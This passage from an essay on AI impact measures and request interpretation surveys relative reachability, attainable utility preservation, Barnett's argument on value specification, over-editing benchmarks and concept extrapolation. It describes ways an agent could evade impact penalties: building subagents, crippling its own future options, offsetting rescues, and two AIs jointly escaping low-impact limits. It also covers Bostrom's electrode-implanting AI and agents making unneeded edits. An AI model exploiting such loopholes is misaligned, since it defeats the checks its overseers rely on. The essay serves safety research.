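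Armstrong noticed the last of these difficulties himself. Suppose two AIs share a task and either would do all of it if the other failed. Each compares the world with one where it did nothing, sees that its partner would have produced almost the same result, and concludes that it has almost no impact. Together they can change the world as much as they like. Armstrong and Levinstein use the same effect to stop an asteroid. Alice works out one coordinate for aiming a laser and Bob works out the other. Each cares only about worlds where the other is off, and in those worlds the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. But both are on, so the laser hits. The scheme breaks down if they can see each other, because each would then have to explain away clear evidence that the other is on.

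The particular cases share a dilemma about which consequences to allow. When an AI cures cancer, patients notice, hospitals lose income and the population rises. Nobody wants the AI to prevent any of this. But if the penalty exempts everything that follows from the cure, it also exempts the effects of a cure that replicates itself and consumes the biosphere. People can tell these cases apart because they are happy with one and horrified by the other, but that judgement depends on human values. Low impact was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify those values.

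Arbital considers a rule that allows whatever consequences most ways of doing the task would have. Most cures would let patients notice that they were well, and very few would consume the biosphere. But the rule would also allow an AI shutting down a nuclear plant to release some radioactivity if a typical shutdown would, even though the AI should try to prevent any release. The article leaves open whether a better rule exists.

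### Counting lost options

Later researchers tried to avoid the dilemma by measuring which options an action closes off, instead of which facts it changes. They worked in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start with the agent's reward and subtract β · d(s; s′), where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and β is a weight. Their measure is

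d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ<sub>x</sub> max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from s. R is 1 if the agent is already at x, lower if getting there takes longer, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If travel time doesn't matter, and breaking a vase makes four of ten previously reachable states permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.4.

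They tested several baselines in tiny grid environments. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. In another, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs, scaled so that 1 was the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. With discounted relative reachability, the version in which slower routes count for less, the baseline made all the difference:

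| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The state when the agent started | 0: takes the sushi away | Performs well |
| The state if it had never acted | Close to 1 | 0: puts the vase back to break |
| The state if it had skipped its latest action | Close to 1 | Performs well |

An agent that must keep its starting state within reach has a reason to take the sushi away, because eating it can't be undone. The vase result is a small example of offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent collects its reward for rescuing it and then undoes the rescue so that the vase breaks as expected. The last baseline, stepwise inaction, penalizes the rescue only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

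Stepwise inaction has its own weakness, because it assumes that doing nothing is safe. If an agent driving on a winding road lets go of the wheel, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because it is compared with a crash.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the reward it could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

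R(s, a) − λ · Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)| / Σ<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)

where R is now the reward for its real task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 after doing nothing and 7 and 8 after some action. The penalty is λ times (3 + 2)/16, or about 0.31λ. Gains count as well as losses, because an agent that dodges its own shutdown can achieve more of nearly everything.

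The experiment used five small grids, each tempting the agent to misbehave in a different way: by shoving a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. With 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and λ at 0.67, the agent behaved as well as possible in all five. An ordinary agent did so in two, and relative reachability with the never-acted baseline did so in three. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it had their baseline and also penalised gains, so those choices probably account for most of the agent's success. Surprisingly, five random goals were enough, though nobody had chosen them with crates or people in mind. Turner and colleagues attribute this to serious damage making most goals harder to achieve.

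Attainable utility preservation removes the motive for offsetting deaths after a cure, because its penalty doesn't refer to death rates. But it provides little protection. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the options this method protects are the agent's own. An AI that could do just as much in a world with half as many people would incur no penalty for the loss of the other half.

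### An agent that ties its own hands

In February 2020 Armstrong showed, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, how an agent could escape such a penalty by building a helper. In his example, a robot's goal is to have a blue button pressed, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. It builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever serves the first robot's goal. Throughout the work, the first robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so the penalty is zero. Once the helper is running, the first robot does nothing forever. Stepwise inaction compares each of its actions with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero while the helper pursues the goal without restriction.

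Simulating events further ahead doesn't close the loophole, because the helper can preserve the first robot's abilities for as long as that robot behaves as the simulation assumes, and act without restraint when it behaves differently. The never-acted baseline works better in that it still stops the agent from making itself too weak, but it mostly fails to stop the agent from gaining power through a helper.

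The agent can also lower the penalty without a helper by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what it *could* do later. If the robot modifies itself so that it can't turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

Turner responded by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's real goal, so that the agent is penalized for becoming better able to achieve that goal. A helper that kept this ability low would defeat the purpose of building it. Armstrong relayed a way around this too, in which the agent builds a helper that holds the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on schedule, but not if it is finished a turn late. Working on the helper and pausing then leave the agent equally able to achieve its goal, so the work incurs no penalty. Turner largely accepted the point but expected a better design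 to fix the problem, because he had solved earlier problems that people had declared fatal.

That record is some reason for hope, but Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that repeated patching ends when people run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe. Turner's revision also gives up a good deal, because the new penalty doesn't cover damage that doesn't make an agent better at its main task, such as breaking a vase.

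### What the penalty can still do

Most of this evidence comes from grids with a handful of squares. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends it to more complex environments based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce elaborate patterns. Recent researchers have kept the penalty relative to a baseline, but often let people decide what it measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility preservation to any scoring function and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This is progress on setting μ, at least where mistakes are frequent and survivable, but it gives little assurance about a takeover, because even a low long-run rate allows one to happen.

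*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having a side effect only if, compared with doing nothing, it changes something named in a contract, such as a financial ledger or a database, and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of *harm* relative to a reference action, so it doesn't penalize a patient's recovery. Both papers make the value judgement that Arbital suggested might be unavoidable.

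For limited jobs this trade-off is reasonable. An office agent can avoid changing the wrong database without a theory of human welfare. Agents do need some such restraint. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs by 11 frontier models. An impact measure could also be useful without controlling the AI directly. Arbital suggests using one to list a plan's effects in order of size, so that the operators can question the large ones before the AI acts. For example, they would approve the fall in cancer deaths but reject the killings that cancel it out.

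The approach is much weaker for the requests Armstrong started with. Someone who asks for a richer and less unequal world wants large effects, and a general penalty on impact counts against all of them. To exempt the good ones, people would have to go through the consequences of a transformed economy and decide which are welcome. The original request was attractive because it seemed to spare them that work.

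## Leaving the interpretation to a system that understands the request

People may not need to write down a closeness measure if an AI already interprets "the same, but..." the way they mean it. If someone describes the replacement disease to a current language model and asks whether a person who wants to end malaria had this in mind, the model will answer no and give a sensible reason. It will also reject the world with the extra road accidents.

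### Barnett's argument

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a general version of this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He was responding to older writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), much of which treats telling a machine what we want as a hard problem in its own right. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump is one example. Another is a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed a scene from *Fantasia* and called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

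Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them. An AI could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. To specify them, people need something they can consult for a sound judgment of any outcome they describe. Barnett argues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to providing this. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended instead of what they literally said. He expected its successors to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. MIRI's writers had expected this to be difficult because human values are complex, and he thinks they should now regard alignment as somewhat easier than they did. He doesn't claim that the problem is solved or that GPT-4 cares about human welfare.

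The argument is a strong response to "like this world, but...". A language model can do a fair job of the accuracy test that Armstrong's 2017 proposal assumed, compare two descriptions, and play the devil's advocate. It can often guess the common-sense causal model a speaker has in mind. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values mainly shows that an AI has to learn them, because nobody can write them out by hand. The weights in the malaria example were an attempt to do so.

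### Is ordinary judgement good enough?

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than ordinary human judgement, since Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements "you would make". That seems right for working out what a request means. But Barnett also says that someone could hypothetically get a benevolent AI by connecting a value function with this level of judgement to a maximiser. Ordinary judgement is too weak for that purpose, because Armstrong's marketing worlds are the ones that best fool an ordinary inspector.

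Suppose a model rates terrible worlds correctly except for one in a million, which it rates as perfect. If a planner shows it twenty terrible worlds, the chance that it rates any of them as perfect is about 1 in 50,000. If the planner searches a billion terrible worlds for the highest rating, it will find about a thousand rated as perfect, and these will outrank every good world with a visible flaw. So it is much safer to have the model interpret the request and check a few plans than to have a powerful search maximise the model's rating.

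The argument also assumes that the request has a meaning the AI can know. "No malaria, and no new disease instead" clearly has one, but "Richer and less unequal" may not, because, as Armstrong says in the AXRP interview, people have conflicting feelings about equality. He thinks telling a story the right way can make almost any behaviour look fair. If so, an AI that predicted the speaker perfectly would predict different answers to different descriptions of the same world, and would still have to choose between them.

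### Understanding a request and wanting to fulfil it

MIRI's usual reply is that "the genie knows but doesn't care". On this view, the hard part was always making an AI care about what people want, so its understanding of what they want is little reassurance. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes gives an example from evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't then find contraceptives abhorrent.

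Barnett answers that MIRI expected both parts to be hard. In the essay behind the slogan, Rob Bensinger warns about an AI that follows the goal its programmers wrote *too* exactly, against their intentions, which is a worry about specification. Barnett also points out that language models both understand and carry out the instructions people intend, and he didn't expect near-future models to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

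This good behaviour is evidence, but how strong it is depends on what else could produce the same behaviour. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by pleasing the sponsor in the ordinary sense. Later it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The AI never pretended to be helpful, and until that point nobody could have distinguished it from an AI with the right goal by watching what it did.

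Critics of Barnett add that learning corrects false beliefs much more reliably than wrong goals. A model that reasons badly about chemistry will make bad predictions, probably in other subjects too, whereas a model with a slightly wrong goal can predict everything perfectly. Optimists reply that trainers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise bad predictions. This works only in situations that trainers can set up and judge. They can correct a model a million times for rewriting the wrong file, but they can't let it reorganise the world economy, see whether people like the result and then adjust its goals.

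### What current models leave alone

Researchers can measure whether a model leaves the rest alone when "the rest" is a picture or a file, but they still need a measure of closeness. *Agent Banana* (2026), a paper on image editing, points out that the standard similarity scores for whole images penalise valid edits and accidental damage equally, a flaw the malaria measure also had.

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, get around this with a separate checklist for each request. Their benchmark has 2,740 editing tasks, and each checklist covers both what should change and what should stay the same. An AI judge records the failures item by item and then gives scores from 0 to 5. These are some of the results for edits to a single image:

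| Model | Requested change made | Rest preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 4.298 | 4.049 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct-Distil | 4.020 | 4.175 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 4.120 | 3.469 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2.056 | 3.343 |

FLUX.2 dev preserved the rest of the image almost as well as Qwen-Image-3.0 but mostly failed to make the requested change. A preservation score means little by itself, because a model can score well by doing nothing. He and colleagues suspect something like this in the Hunyuan model, which preserved images well when asked to change people's actions but often left the change incomplete. High overall scores also hide failures. Of the 644 GPT-Image-2 results that scored at least 4 overall, 48.9% failed badly on at least one checklist item.

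Small errors also accumulate. *ACEdit* (2026) reports tests in which models made ten edits in a row to the same image. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means fewer unrequested changes, the base model scored 3.03 and the paper's improved method 3.85.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of the correct solutions to 400 short programming problems, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. One solution needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added sixty, including input checks that no test required. Across the leading models, the average edit exceeded the smallest repair by 19.5% of the code's length. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess fell to 13.1% and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

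That instruction amounts to "like this program, but...", and it removed about a third of the excess. The models evidently understood it. Without it, they seem to have read "fix my function" as a request for a more robust function, a possible reading but usually the wrong one. This supports Barnett, because a plain sentence partly substituted for a closeness measure. It also shows that a model can understand a preference for small changes and still make many unnecessary ones.

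The newer models that Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* look better. The Microsoft researchers collected 7,660 successful code changes by 18 models working as agents on larger projects. They undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On 500 tasks from real Python projects, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. On average, about 11% of an agent's blocks of code were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' own changes.

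A stricter check reversed that comparison and put the developers 4.5 percentage points ahead. But it partly used the developer's solution as its standard, which favours developers, so it is hard to say who edits more cleanly. Two other results are more worrying. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% changed how the program behaved, even though every test still passed. And when they asked the models to justify each change and drop those they couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code.

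### From a file to the world

These are respectable results for requests about a picture or a file. The typical failure is an extra input check or a slightly altered background, which is much less serious than a replacement disease. But the studies depend on conditions that a request about the world doesn't meet. The original picture still exists, so anyone can compare it with the edited one. Goel and colleagues could undo one block of code at a time and run the program again, but nobody can undo one part of a malaria programme and rerun the decade to see what difference it made.

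"The rest" is also easier to specify in a picture than in the world. A checklist for a single image most often has six to ten items, and turning someone's coat red doesn't require changing anything else, apart from a reflection or two. Ending malaria *should* change how many children survive, what clinics do and how large schools need to be. A system that was excellent at preserving backgrounds would have learned little about which of these changes to welcome.

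Code is a closer comparison because a changed line can affect the rest of a program, and the passing tests missed many changes in behaviour. Agents that work on live systems are closer still, and they sometimes cause side effects that nobody authorised. But none of these evaluations gives a model the power to do what Bostrom's AI does with the electrodes, so they can't show how it would treat an ordinary request if it had far more ways to carry it out.

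### Extending a concept to a changed world

Armstrong's later work addresses the part of the problem that remains when an AI understands ordinary requests. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a short primer he wrote with Franklin, Gorman and other colleagues, illustrates it with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing many "deaths".

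Franklin and colleagues call this model splintering. They argue that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of features that usually occur together, and that when the world changes enough, they no longer do. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Armstrong adds in his collection *Concept extrapolation key posts* that this is unavoidable because training data never covers everything.

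Carrying out a request for one large change moves the world away from the one in which people learned to use the request's words. In the present world, a low income usually goes together with insecurity, worse health and little influence, so "less unequal" can refer to all of them at once. Suppose an AI makes everyone rich and equalises incomes, but a few people control the machines that produce the wealth and so have more influence than everyone else. Before the AI separated income from influence, nobody had to decide which of them "less unequal" referred to.

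Armstrong proposes that an AI should notice when features that occurred together in training stop doing so, and then produce several candidate meanings. In a toy example from his AXRP interview, every smiling face in the training images has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". When the AI later sees faces with the wrong word, it should recognise that its goal could have concerned either the expression or the text. He considers asking a human to choose only a stopgap, and thinks the bigger challenge is including the right meaning among the candidates at all.

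He also suggests being conservative across the candidates, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one world scores 100 for equal incomes and 1 for equal influence, while another scores 20 for both. If the AI simply added the scores, it would choose the lopsided world, by 101 to 40. With base-10 logarithms, the lopsided world gets 2 + 0 = 2 and the balanced one about 1.3 + 1.3 = 2.6, so the AI chooses the balanced one. This protects every meaning on the list but nothing that was left off it, such as freedom of speech, so the problem of missing variables recurs as a problem of missing candidates. Language models probably help with this, because they can easily list a dozen things that "less unequal" might mean.

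Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, raised a harder objection. Any concept can be extended in silly ways. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might go on wanting one, or might want one only until some unrelated number reaches a new record, and a low one from then on. These two extensions agree on every case so far but are opposites after the record, so no cautious mixture can satisfy both. Armstrong replied that nothing in people's behaviour suggests such a reversal, and that people would reject it if asked. This is a good answer, but it relies on knowledge of what people find relevant. Armstrong accepts that programmers may have to build in some of their own value judgements, and he thinks experiments are needed to find out whether the whole approach works.

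The instruction to keep "as much of its meaning as possible" also needs a measure of closeness, but between meanings instead of worlds. Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extension is from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He grants that the result contradicts, perhaps hugely, what the original authors intended. If an AI extended "less unequal" just as successfully, it might produce a world that the person who asked for it would reject. The AI's designers would have to decide in advance whether that person could stop it.
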